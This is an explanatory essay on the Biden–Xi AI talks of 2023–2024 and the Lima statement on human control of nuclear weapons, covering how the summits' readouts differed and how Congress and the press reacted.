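# How American politics received the Biden–Xi AI talks and the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

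## What did Biden and Xi agree about AI in 2023 and 2024?

Between November 2023 and November 2024, the United States and China reached a few small understandings on artificial intelligence. On 15 November 2023, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (the Woodside agreement). Officials held one round of those talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (the Geneva meeting). On 16 November 2024, in Lima, at their last meeting while Biden was president, the two leaders affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (the Lima statement). Whether a president gains or loses at home by dealing with a rival depends partly on what he conceded, and these texts are short enough to examine almost word by word.

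### Readouts and political commitments

The two governments signed no joint text on AI at any of these meetings. Each published a readout, its own summary of the meeting. Each side chooses what to include and describes the other's remarks in its own words, so the two versions can differ considerably. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), Biden assures Xi that the United States does not seek to contain or suppress China's development. That assurance is missing from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), where Biden stresses near the top that the two countries are in competition. A point in both readouts is one that both governments are willing to acknowledge publicly, while a point in only one mainly shows what that government wanted its audience to hear.

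Biden and Xi made political commitments, which are promises between governments that have no legal force. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Congress has to legislate when an agreement needs new money or a change in the law. An agreement to hold talks needs neither step, and nor does a statement of principle that matches existing American policy, so Biden could make these promises on his own authority. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*, published around the time of the Woodside summit, noted that US law arguably prevents a president from accepting binding restrictions on military AI without Congress. Congress never voted on Biden's commitments, but it separately put a version of the nuclear principle into the annual defence law, as Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025.

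A president can easily drop a political commitment made by a predecessor. When reporters in Lima asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry out the understanding on AI, he answered, "No, obviously not," according to the White House transcript.

### Woodside, 15 November 2023

The White House included one sentence on AI in its readout of the Woodside meeting, writing that both leaders saw a need for talks between their governments to deal with "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. At his press conference afterwards, Biden listed the talks third, after fentanyl and military communications, and said the two countries would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues associated with artificial intelligence".

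The Chinese readout mentions AI several times, but never together with risk or safety. It lists AI beside climate change as an "emerging" area of common interest, and again among fields for cooperation that include counternarcotics and science and technology. According to the readout, the presidents agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various areas "including China-U.S. government talks on AI". In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023), Foreign Minister Wang Yi confirmed that the two sides had "agreed to establish government talks on artificial intelligence" and listed the talks under global governance, next to climate.

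Both governments publicly acknowledged the talks, but only the American one told its public what they were for. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, compared the two texts and found the Chinese one "more vague". It added that neither the form nor the substance of the discussions was clear. Neither government named a date, an agenda or the agencies that would take part.

The two governments disagreed about the real problem as well as the wording. In the Chinese readout, Xi complains that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests, and says that stifling China's technological progress is a way of containing it. In the American readout, Biden insists that he will keep preventing the use of advanced US technology against American security. That dispute included AI chips, so an American official could take "talks on AI" to mean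 talks about dangerous systems, while a Chinese official could take it as an opening to discuss access to technology.

Neither side mentioned nuclear weapons in its sentences on AI. Four days before the summit, however, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, had reported that the leaders would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons and from the control of nuclear warheads, citing unnamed sources. Breaking Defense recounted that story but saw no sign that either country would accept a binding restriction.

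### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Officials met six months later. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who heads the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting with them. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, although the dialogue later led to the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

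In *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, Watson (2024) reported for the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, that the two sides "exchanged perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management" and that the United States "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its readout on a WeChat blog, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated. The readout omits the American complaint and says that China had taken "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. The Chinese side also wanted the United Nations to lead on global AI rules, while Watson mentioned only building global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

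Both governments called the exchange constructive in their accounts, and China now acknowledged that AI "poses risks" as well as opportunities, which it had not done in the Woodside readout. But neither government announced an agreement, a joint project or a date for a second session, and no second session took place under Biden.

### From warning to launch order

The Lima statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in a longer process. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, inform the president and carry launch orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives an estimate of some 250 separate systems in the American architecture, on the ground, in the air and in space. Infrared satellites and ground radars detect a launch and track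 the missiles. The warning system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as these, so that a fault in one type of sensor should not be mistaken for an attack. The president then joins an emergency call with his defense secretary and the most senior commanders, who give him their assessment and his options. He alone decides whether to launch. To do so, he picks a prepared plan from the briefcase that a military aide carries near him (or, if there is time, asks for a new one), proves his identity with codes from a card and gives the order. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then carries it out with bombers, submarines or missiles in silos.

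The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russian territory, and perhaps half that if fired from the sea close to the American coast. Some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide how to respond. Military commanders can advise him, but neither they nor Congress can overrule him.

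AI could enter this chain at several points without making the decision itself. Erin Dumbacher, who worked on the Lima commitment as a government official, writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that most of the upgrades now under way replace analog equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. She names early warning, the integration of intelligence data and nuclear planning as likely exceptions. The main danger she sees is that software could feed wrong information into the system, so that a human would still make the decision but would base it on a machine's mistake.

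### The American position before Lima

The United States had already made a broader promise than the one it later got from China. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that the major powers each affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that the United States discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia and China. In 2022 *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, committed the three countries to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and assessment, and "executing" covers carrying out the order, so the promise applies to most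 of the chain just described.

In October 2022 the Biden administration repeated the pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, using the phrase human "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the phrase to a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a person has to select and authorise the target before a weapon engages it. A person "on the loop" can only stop a machine that is already acting. The American pledge still allows AI in nuclear systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

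The United States then tried to get other countries to make the same commitment. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, records that Washington had long preferred non-binding understandings on military AI to a treaty. On 16 February 2023, the State Department presented a non-binding Political Declaration at a conference in The Hague. Its first version asked all states to keep human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words as in 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated that sentence as one of the document's main proposals.

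The sentence on nuclear weapons had been removed by the time Vice President Kamala Harris announced, on 1 November 2023, that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The endorsed text has ten measures on matters such as testing, training and senior oversight, and none concerns nuclear weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints it with a commentary. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, explained the removal on 13 November, two days before the Woodside meeting. She said that many governments had welcomed the sentence, but that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion, and her department removed the sentence "so that it did not become a stumbling block for States to endorse".

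The removal did not change the United States' own commitment. In Geneva in July 2024, ten weeks after the AI talks there, Alexandra Bell, a State Department official for nuclear affairs, still called the 2022 commitment a "clear red line" (Bell 2024, *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*). She said that Washington had encouraged China and Russia to make the same commitment, and that Sullivan's 2023 proposal for all five nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep a human in the loop had not found consensus.

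### Lima, 16 November 2024

Four months after Bell's speech, China agreed to part of what the Americans had asked for, after declining for years. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's text, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has the same sentence except that the presidents "stressed" the need. The two governments' published wording matches more closely on this point than on any other about AI in these three meetings.

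Apart from the sentence on nuclear weapons, the two readouts differ in the same way as those from Woodside a year earlier. The White House readout says the leaders wished to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner", while the Chinese readout doesn't mention military AI. The American text again mentions addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety, while the Chinese one keeps only the call for international cooperation and AI "for good and for all".

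That sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" in either readout, but it appears in the paragraph on AI in both. Sullivan told reporters that the statement was about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine" and that the two countries had never made it before. Asked whether China's position had changed, he replied only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside".

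The Lima wording is narrower than the American commitment of 2022 because it covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, not the actions that inform the decision or carry it out. A government could let software assess radar data, rank the president's options and help transmit his order, and still comply with the wording of the Lima statement as long as a person made the choice. The United States had already made the broader political commitment, so Biden accepted no new limits in Lima.

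The Lima statement came with no definition of "human control", no timetable for further work and no way for either government to check the other's compliance. When a reporter asked for "a little more meat on the bone", Sullivan said that one has to start with basic principles "and build from there". He distinguished the statement, which limited no weapons on either side, from arms control, which he said concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He described it instead as nuclear risk reduction, the effort to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He did not think there was an imminent danger that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and he would not predict further steps, which he said were up to Beijing. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions or constraints for AI in nuclear operations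 and were not discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice.

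## How did Congress and the press receive the 2023 agreement to hold AI talks?

Few members of Congress commented on the Woodside agreement when Biden announced it. Republicans attacked the summit as a whole, and Democrats mostly talked about fentanyl, the synthetic opioid that Mexican cartels make largely from Chinese chemicals. Reporters usually put the AI talks behind fentanyl and military contacts, and several news organisations left AI out of their headlines and opening lines. A newspaper story that turned out to be wrong had caused the only burst of excitement about AI, before the summit.

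### The ban that never came

On 11 November 2023, four days before the leaders met, the South China Morning Post published an exclusive by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*. Citing two unnamed sources, they reported that the two presidents were about to announce "a landmark agreement" and that the dangers of AI were expected to be a major focus of the summit.

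The pledge they described would have kept AI out of the control of nuclear warheads, which was close to what Washington had already promised in 2022. It would also have banned AI from autonomous weapons such as drones, which would have reversed American policy. Breaking Defense explained that the Biden administration had spent nine months building support for voluntary norms on military AI, an approach that also helped it fend off the binding ban that campaigners against "killer robots" wanted. The word "ban" also meant less in Beijing than in Washington, because China counts a weapon as autonomous only if no human oversees it and nobody can switch it off after launch. China could therefore endorse a ban and still build nearly everything a modern military is likely to want.

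Officials and specialists were cautious before the summit. Matt Murray, the US ambassador to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), whose San Francisco meeting had brought Xi to California, told reporters that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the two sides "may not be there yet". Other news organisations had reported only that China wanted a wider dialogue on AI, which was much closer to what happened. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, said the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and control with China, and one former official thought a nuclear pledge would be easy to agree on. The newspaper's sources had probably heard about a real subject of discussion and mistaken it for a finished deal.

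The story still raised expectations. Breaking Defense reported that hopes for some kind of joint statement had been high since that Saturday, and at least one newspaper judged the summit's outcome against them. On 16 November The Washington Times (2023) recalled rumours of a deal to ban AI in weaponry, "including nuclear warheads and drones", almost the same list the South China Morning Post had given. The paper said Biden's team reported only that both leaders saw risks in AI worth tackling and wanted the technology to be safer, and it described the outcome as "no AI deal". Biden had promised only talks among experts, so the result looked like a failure only to readers who had expected a ban.

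Interest in a nuclear rule also continued after the summit. In *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties*, Gupta (2024) wrote in January that the new working group aimed to prevent unsupervised AI from dictating the command of critical weapons, especially nuclear ones, and that fully autonomous weapons were another proposed subject. Neither government had included such an aim in its readout. The Lima statement later covered the nuclear part of the reported pledge, but Biden and Xi never agreed on the part about drones.

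### The ten demands

House Republicans had set out their own criteria for judging the summit before the South China Morning Post's story appeared. On 9 November the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023), created that January to study strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), published a letter to Biden dated the day before. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, and its twelve other Republican members signed the letter, but none of its Democrats did.

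Gallagher and his colleagues wrote that they shared Biden's wish to deter a war, but they complained that the administration had delayed or dropped measures against China to get Beijing to talk, "all for poorly defined benefit". For over two years, they wrote, the administration had not sanctioned a single Chinese or Hong Kong official for eroding Hong Kong's autonomy. They added that since January 2021 it had sanctioned ten Chinese entities for illegal fishing but only six officials for human rights violations in Tibet and Xinjiang. They called the policy "aimless, zombie-like engagement" and told Biden to end it if Xi did not deliver.

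By "engagement" they meant the long-standing American policy of improving relations with China through regular contact, which Gallagher thought was still being pursued even though it had failed. He was making this charge well before anyone knew that the summit would produce AI talks. The phrase is in the headline of an interview he gave to Voice of America on 26 October (Lee 2023, *VOA Interview*), where he also warned that concessions only encourage Beijing to behave more aggressively.

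The signatories wanted China to announce ten actions before the APEC summit ended:

- release all US citizens whom the American government considers wrongfully detained;
- let all Americans under exit bans leave the country;
- require Chinese firms to check who is buying the chemicals used to make fentanyl;
- stop near-collisions with, and unsafe intercepts of, American ships and aircraft;
- stop military operations on Taiwan's side of the median line, the informal boundary down the Taiwan Strait;
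- stop harassing Philippine supply missions around Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea;
- lift the exit ban on Ayshem Mamut, whose son had chaired a US commission on religious freedom;
- free the publisher Jimmy Lai and the "Hong Kong 47", a group of pro-democracy advocates, and drop the charges against them;
- release three detained relatives of Uyghur-Americans;
- suspend a programme in Xinjiang that the signatories described as a key part of China's forced labour system.

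They did not mention AI in the letter, and discussed technology only as something to keep from China. They praised the administration's controls on semiconductor exports and its restrictions on outbound investment, "which we have strongly supported", but complained that it was adding fewer Chinese organisations each year to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Free Malaysia Today's *Republicans demand Biden challenge China’s Xi on fentanyl, prisoners* (2023) compared the letter's ten demands to a list that Beijing had presented to American officials in 2021.

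The letter is dated three days before the South China Morning Post's report, so its signers could not have been responding to that story, and their silence on AI is weak evidence of what they thought about AI talks. But their demands show what kind of result they would have accepted. In all ten, they asked China to take or stop an action that Americans could see for themselves, such as letting a prisoner go home or leaving a supply boat alone. An agreement to discuss AI risk could not meet that standard, however well the discussions went.

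On the day of the summit, Gallagher went to San Francisco and made the demands conditions for any talks. He said that "these negotiations cannot take place at gunpoint" and that the United States "cannot negotiate with hostage takers, whether it's Hamas or the CCP", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairman Gallagher on San Francisco Welcoming Xi Jinping with Open Arms* (2023). He had earlier urged Biden to "walk away from the table" if China would not deal with the most basic issues, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans tell Biden to ‘reverse his misguided policy’*.

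### What Republicans said after the summit

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the summit "yet another fruitless meeting with the Chinese Communist Party". He said that holding such meetings "without getting anything in return" made the United States "look incredibly weak". His staff wrote in the introduction to his statement, which the committee published as *McCaul on President Biden's Disappointing Meeting with Chairman Xi* (2023), that four hours of talks had yielded only "a mere promise of more meetings in the future".

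McCaul named one concession, the removal from the Entity List of an organisation "known to conduct human rights abuses". Gupta identifies the organisation as the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science, which the United States had blacklisted in 2020 over the mass surveillance of Uyghurs. Biden agreed to take it off the list in return for Chinese cooperation against fentanyl, so the concession had nothing to do with AI.

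McCaul had not ruled out diplomacy with China altogether. On the eve of the summit, he and Representative Young Kim wrote "We support diplomacy" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Kim on Upcoming Biden-Xi Meeting*, but asked Biden to put democratic allies ahead of "more useless photo ops with authoritarian adversaries". They also told him to use his time at APEC to protect "critical and emerging technologies". In another statement before the summit, the committee's *McCaul Urges Biden to Prioritize US Hostages in China*, McCaul opposed even an increase in "people to people ties", because he thought they would put more Americans at risk of detention. He didn't mention AI in any of the three statements.

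Nikki Haley, then running for the Republican presidential nomination, told the Fox News host Sean Hannity "how embarrassing this all is". According to The Washington Times, she cited the absence of illegal immigration from the talks as a sign of Biden's weakness. The Washington Examiner's *Nikki Haley calls Biden meeting with Xi Jinping ‘embarrassing’* listed AI among the subjects the presidents had discussed, but the remark it quoted from her was about the meeting itself. She had already said that Biden had "begged for this meeting", in the Haley Campaign's *Haley to Biden* (2023), a 10 November press release whose headline told him to stop talking about the weather with China. It accused Biden of cosying up to Beijing to get a climate deal. Climate is the closest parallel to AI on the summit's agenda, since both involve a danger that the two countries share, and Haley mocked cooperation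 on it.

Gallagher came closest to describing the AI talks when he said, in a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner, that a year of effort had so far produced only "promises of future talks and potentially new pandas". The Woodside agreement on AI was a promise of future talks, although his phrase also covers military contacts. He then turned to the dinner where American executives had paid up to $40,000 to eat with Xi, and imagined one of them telling Xi, "This Sauvignon blanc is really nice, congrats on crushing civil society in Hong Kong." The Select Committee's X account posted a list of the executives who attended.

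Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator, went further than McCaul. In his office's *Senator Schmitt Statement on Joe Biden’s Meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023), he said "healthy cooperation is not possible" with the Chinese Communist Party and accused Biden of "empty engagement, appeasement, and doling out concessions". The Republican National Committee published its attack, *Biden And Xi — Together Again!* (2023), before the meeting began. It lists eleven complaints about Biden's record as president, including the Chinese spy balloon, TikTok and the origins of Covid, and nine older quotations and votes. None of them concerns AI, although the South China Morning Post's story had been out for four days.

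Gallagher's line about hostage takers and Schmitt's remark about cooperation are objections to dealing with Xi at all, at least until China changed its conduct, so they would count against AI talks of any design. McCaul's complaint about the Entity List is about what the United States conceded, and it barely applies to the AI talks, for which neither government's readout records any American concession. The charge that the summit had produced little beyond promises to meet again does fit the Woodside agreement, which was so vague that McCaul and Gallagher could fairly have used it as their example. They didn't, and it is hard to say whether they had no quarrel with the idea or thought their voters wouldn't care.

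John Moolenaar of Michigan, who signed the letter, gave Biden some credit for the agreement on fentanyl. In his office's *Moolenaar Statement on Biden, Xi Meeting* (2023), he said China's promise amounted to an admission that it could have stopped the trade long ago. But he acknowledged that Biden "was able to reach this agreement" before telling him to demand more, including the release of detained Americans. Fentanyl was on the list of ten demands, and Moolenaar could connect it to thousands of deaths in his own state, while the AI talks addressed nothing he and his colleagues had asked for.

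### Criticism of the AI talks themselves

The Washington Times did report opposition to the AI talks in particular, describing "pressure from critics warning that the communist government cannot be trusted" to keep any deal. The only critic it names is Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government. According to the paper, he said that the Chinese government was lying, that Washington should call its bluff, and that Biden should warn Xi "publicly and privately" that Chinese interference through AI in the 2024 elections would meet a strong response. His proposed warning is not a reason for Biden to refuse to discuss AI with Xi.

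The article also described pressure from Biden's own party, where Senator Edward Markey argued that only a law would bind later presidents. The paper reported that Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, had told lawmakers that week that it would be harder to stop enemies from using software and AI tools than to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He was not talking about the summit, but if he was right, any promise from China on AI would be difficult to check.

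Distrust of Beijing was widespread in Congress. National Journal's *Congress skeptical of Biden's breakthroughs with Beijing* reported beneath its headline that lawmakers considered China an unreliable partner that would take advantage of the thaw. Neither the headline nor that line mentions AI.

### What Democrats said

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, defended the policy Gallagher was attacking. On 6 November, at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he said he "respectfully" disagreed with the criticism because only direct talks would let Americans explain to Xi what would follow if China continued its provocations. He noted that some Republicans were "a little uncomfortable with the amount of dialogue" at the top, but said he thought it "a very good thing".

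In CSIS's *What's Next for US-China Relations* (2023), his host, Jude Blanchette, raised a sharper version of the Republican worry. He asked whether China might hold out the prospect of cooperation on matters such as climate change, "AI governance and safety" and food security in order to slow down American measures against it. If so, officials might hold back an export control or a sanction to keep an AI dialogue going, even without making any formal concession. Gallagher's letter had described this risk in general terms. Krishnamoorthi answered that "we're not going to be pulling punches" and that the administration could pursue competition and dialogue together, but he offered no view on AI.

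Two days later he told Semafor that he wanted Biden to use the summit to press Xi on human rights and "economic aggression" and to restore military communications, Fulbright exchanges and commercial flights (Chalfant, 2023, *What the top China committee Democrat wants from a Biden-Xi meeting*). He advised people to "keep our expectations reasonable" and wanted to see "action that backs up whatever is agreed to". That last point was close to what the Republicans were asking for, but he thought the talking should come first.

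Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, did not mention AI when he spoke about Biden's meeting with Xi on the Senate floor on 13 November, two days after the story about the ban. He said he had called Jake Sullivan that day to urge that Biden raise the issues Schumer and a bipartisan group of senators had raised with Xi in Beijing in October. According to the Congressional Record (2023), he began with fentanyl, then asked for fair treatment of American companies and for Chinese pressure on Iran and Russia. He concluded, "I salute President Biden for meeting with President Xi," and then turned to the government shutdown that would begin that Friday unless Congress acted.

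Gupta thought the October trip had made things politically easier for Biden because senators of both parties took part. Bill Cassidy, a Republican, was among those who spoke to Xi about fentanyl. So at least some Senate Republicans saw nothing wrong with meeting Xi if the subject mattered to their voters.

After the summit, Schumer praised the fentanyl agreement as a "pivotal" step in a press release reprinted in Orleans Hub's *Schumer says agreement with China ‘pivotal step forward’ in opioid crisis* (2023). In CBS News' *Sen. Chuck Schumer praises deal between U.S. & China*, he said that "we now have to hold China accountable". Bob Casey, another Democratic senator, had written to Biden on the eve of the summit to remind him of an earlier letter asking American officials to focus on fentanyl and the war between Israel and Hamas (Casey, 2023).

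Democrats therefore supported Biden's meeting with Xi and the fentanyl deal, but their leaders did not cite the AI talks as a reason to support either. The administration had gained a diplomatic result on AI that nobody senior in Congress was defending or attacking by name.

### How the press ranked the AI talks

Biden had put AI third at his press conference, and most reporters followed his order or stopped after the second item. The Associated Press opened its story, *Biden, Xi agree to curb illicit fentanyl, restart military dialogue* (2023), with "modest agreements" on fentanyl and military communications. Fortune carried the same agency's report, by Madhani, Long and Tang (2023), as *Biden and Xi agree to curb illicit fentanyl and restart military communications*, with a headline that added that the two leaders remained "miles apart" on many critical issues. The public radio story on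 the website of Michigan Public (2023) opened with military channels and counternarcotics. For PBS, Schifrin, Sagalyn and colleagues introduced the same two agreements in *Biden pushes for stable U.S. relationship with China during summit with Xi* and said the goal was to steady relations more than to achieve breakthroughs. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Biden, Xi Agree on Military Communications, Curbing Fentanyl* passed on to its members a Reuters sentence that mentioned a presidential hotline but not AI.

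Some headlines did mention AI. Breaking Defense, which covers military affairs, built its headline around the AI talks. Among general reports of the summit, Bloomberg News' *Biden and Xi strike deals on military communications, fentanyl, AI* (2023) generously counted an agreement to hold a dialogue as a "deal", and Voice of America's *Biden Cites Moves on Fentanyl, AI and Military Communications After Xi Meeting* (2023) listed AI second, after fentanyl.

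Headlines and opening sentences show only what editors thought mattered most, and editors had good reasons to put fentanyl and military contacts ahead of the AI talks. They could explain why fentanyl mattered by citing the number of Americans it kills. They could explain the military contacts by saying that China had cut them off after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Biden had offered only one short passage about the AI talks, with no details. Breaking Defense observed that his press conference then turned to fentanyl, Taiwan and Gaza. As he was leaving, a reporter asked whether he still thought Xi was a dictator, and Biden said he did. Beijing condemned the answer, and CNN (2023) gave it its own entry on its live page.

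Wang's (2023) analysis for ABC News, *Biden-Xi summit*, left out AI but covered fentanyl, military contacts, Taiwan, the Middle East, the dictator remark and pandas. Its headline was "Modest outcomes, from fentanyl to pandas", and Wang judged that the outcomes "met the low bar U.S. officials set". Xi had hinted at his dinner with business executives that China might send new pandas to California, a week after the National Zoo in Washington had sent its own back.

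The usual verdict on the summit was "modest." Wang and Gupta meant this as mild praise, since both thought the two sides had aimed for modest results. The news reports did not call the AI talks naive. The Washington Times came closest, citing unnamed critics who thought China could not be trusted. Politicians used harsher language about appeasement and photo opportunities, but they were referring to the summit in general.

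The Carnegie Endowment commentary *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) made the most considered case that the AI talks were useful. Yukon Huang, who wrote its economic part, explained that Biden had little to gain from advertising any cooperation because he "cannot afford to appear conciliatory", given the hostility to China in both parties. Isaac Kardon pointed out that none of the military channels that dominated the coverage was new. China had a habit of suspending such contacts in protest and then offering to resume them as a concession. The AI dialogue, by contrast, was a new item on the two countries' agenda, as Breaking Defense also noticed.

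Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the AI talks "a modest deliverable" and thought Washington should set modest goals for them. He advised against aiming first for formal, binding agreements, which is roughly what the South China Morning Post had led its readers to expect. He thought the rules each country sets at home matter more to the safety of powerful AI systems than anything the two sign together, so American officials should find out how China's rules work and compare methods. They would also have to learn whom to talk to, because the Cyberspace Administration, which writes China's AI regulations, and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had led the Chinese delegation to the British AI summit that month, had different concerns and abilities. Sheehan thought the timing was good because officials in both countries were still working out how to regulate AI and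 might learn from each other.

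## Why did the Geneva meeting of May 2024 win so little credit?

The Biden administration promised very little before the Geneva meeting, roughly as Matt Sheehan had advised after Woodside. National Security Council officials briefed reporters anonymously by telephone on the Friday before the meeting, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported that they expected no joint statement and no "deliverables", meaning results a government can announce. They ruled out technical collaboration with China and cooperation on frontier research, meaning work on the most advanced systems. "Technology protection policies", chiefly the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China, were "not up for negotiation".

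That left a conversation in which the two sides would explain how they defined "risk" and "safety" and describe their own rules. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), issued the day before the meeting, says the purpose is to "exchange views" on how each government understands the risks of advanced AI and tries to address them. Keaten's *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the Americans planned to describe the voluntary commitments they had obtained from leading AI companies and their requirement for safety tests.

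The officials gave several reasons for going. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reports that one compared the talks to Cold War efforts to avoid a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. "Intense competition requires intense diplomacy," an official said on the call, according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024). The officials also wanted to complain directly to the Chinese about Beijing's military and security uses of AI. Another official told reporters that much of the world would find American ideas about safe AI more credible if it saw Washington "engaging seriously" with China. That was probably the most practical benefit anyone named, but it would be felt abroad rather than by American voters.

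This presentation protected Biden from the charge Republicans had made over the Woodside summit, that he made concessions to get meetings. Officials had publicly excluded chips, research and a joint text, which left them little to concede, so a critic would have had to object to talking at all, as Mike Gallagher had in November. But the exclusions also meant that even a good meeting would leave nothing to announce. The officials were just as careful about nuclear weapons, although the State Department had that month publicly urged China to match the American pledge on human control. Asked whether the issue would have priority, one said he "wouldn't prejudge any specifics", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. If he had named a nuclear pledge as the aim, reporters would have treated a meeting without one as a failure.

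### Two delegations with different purposes

The officials, about nine on each side, talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Both delegations combined foreign policy staff with people from technology or economic agencies, but the newsletter Geopolitechs paid more attention to who led them. China's Foreign Ministry put its North America department in charge, although its arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, much as it saw climate talks, and that AI safety came second. The heads of the American delegation, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, both worked on technology and national security, so Washington seemed to expect a professional exchange. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) similarly tied their selection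 to Washington's focus on concrete risks that it could manage or regulate itself.

Four people who were in the room described a disappointing day to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said that his side "took the mandate seriously" while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", though they were professional and courteous. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that the Chinese delegation proposed joint research and development projects. If that is right, the Chinese spent much of the meeting asking for concessions on export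 controls and for joint research, both of which American officials had publicly ruled out a few days earlier.

The Americans disagree on why the Chinese behaved this way. Jake Sullivan thought they were sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual work a person can, and so found talk of losing control over AI "a bit abstract". He also said they see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its dangers. He thinks its companies are behind because they lack computing power. The difference matters when deciding whether to try again. If Sullivan is right, better evidence of danger could change Chinese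 minds, and Center said in 2026 that more Chinese researchers now took the risks seriously. If Remler is right, Beijing already understood the danger and was using its apparent indifference to bargain.

Analysts at two Washington think tanks have drawn a lesson about staffing from these recollections. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) wrote that the United States brought technical experts while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) called the meeting "a mismatch" and said it drifted into politics and trade as a result.

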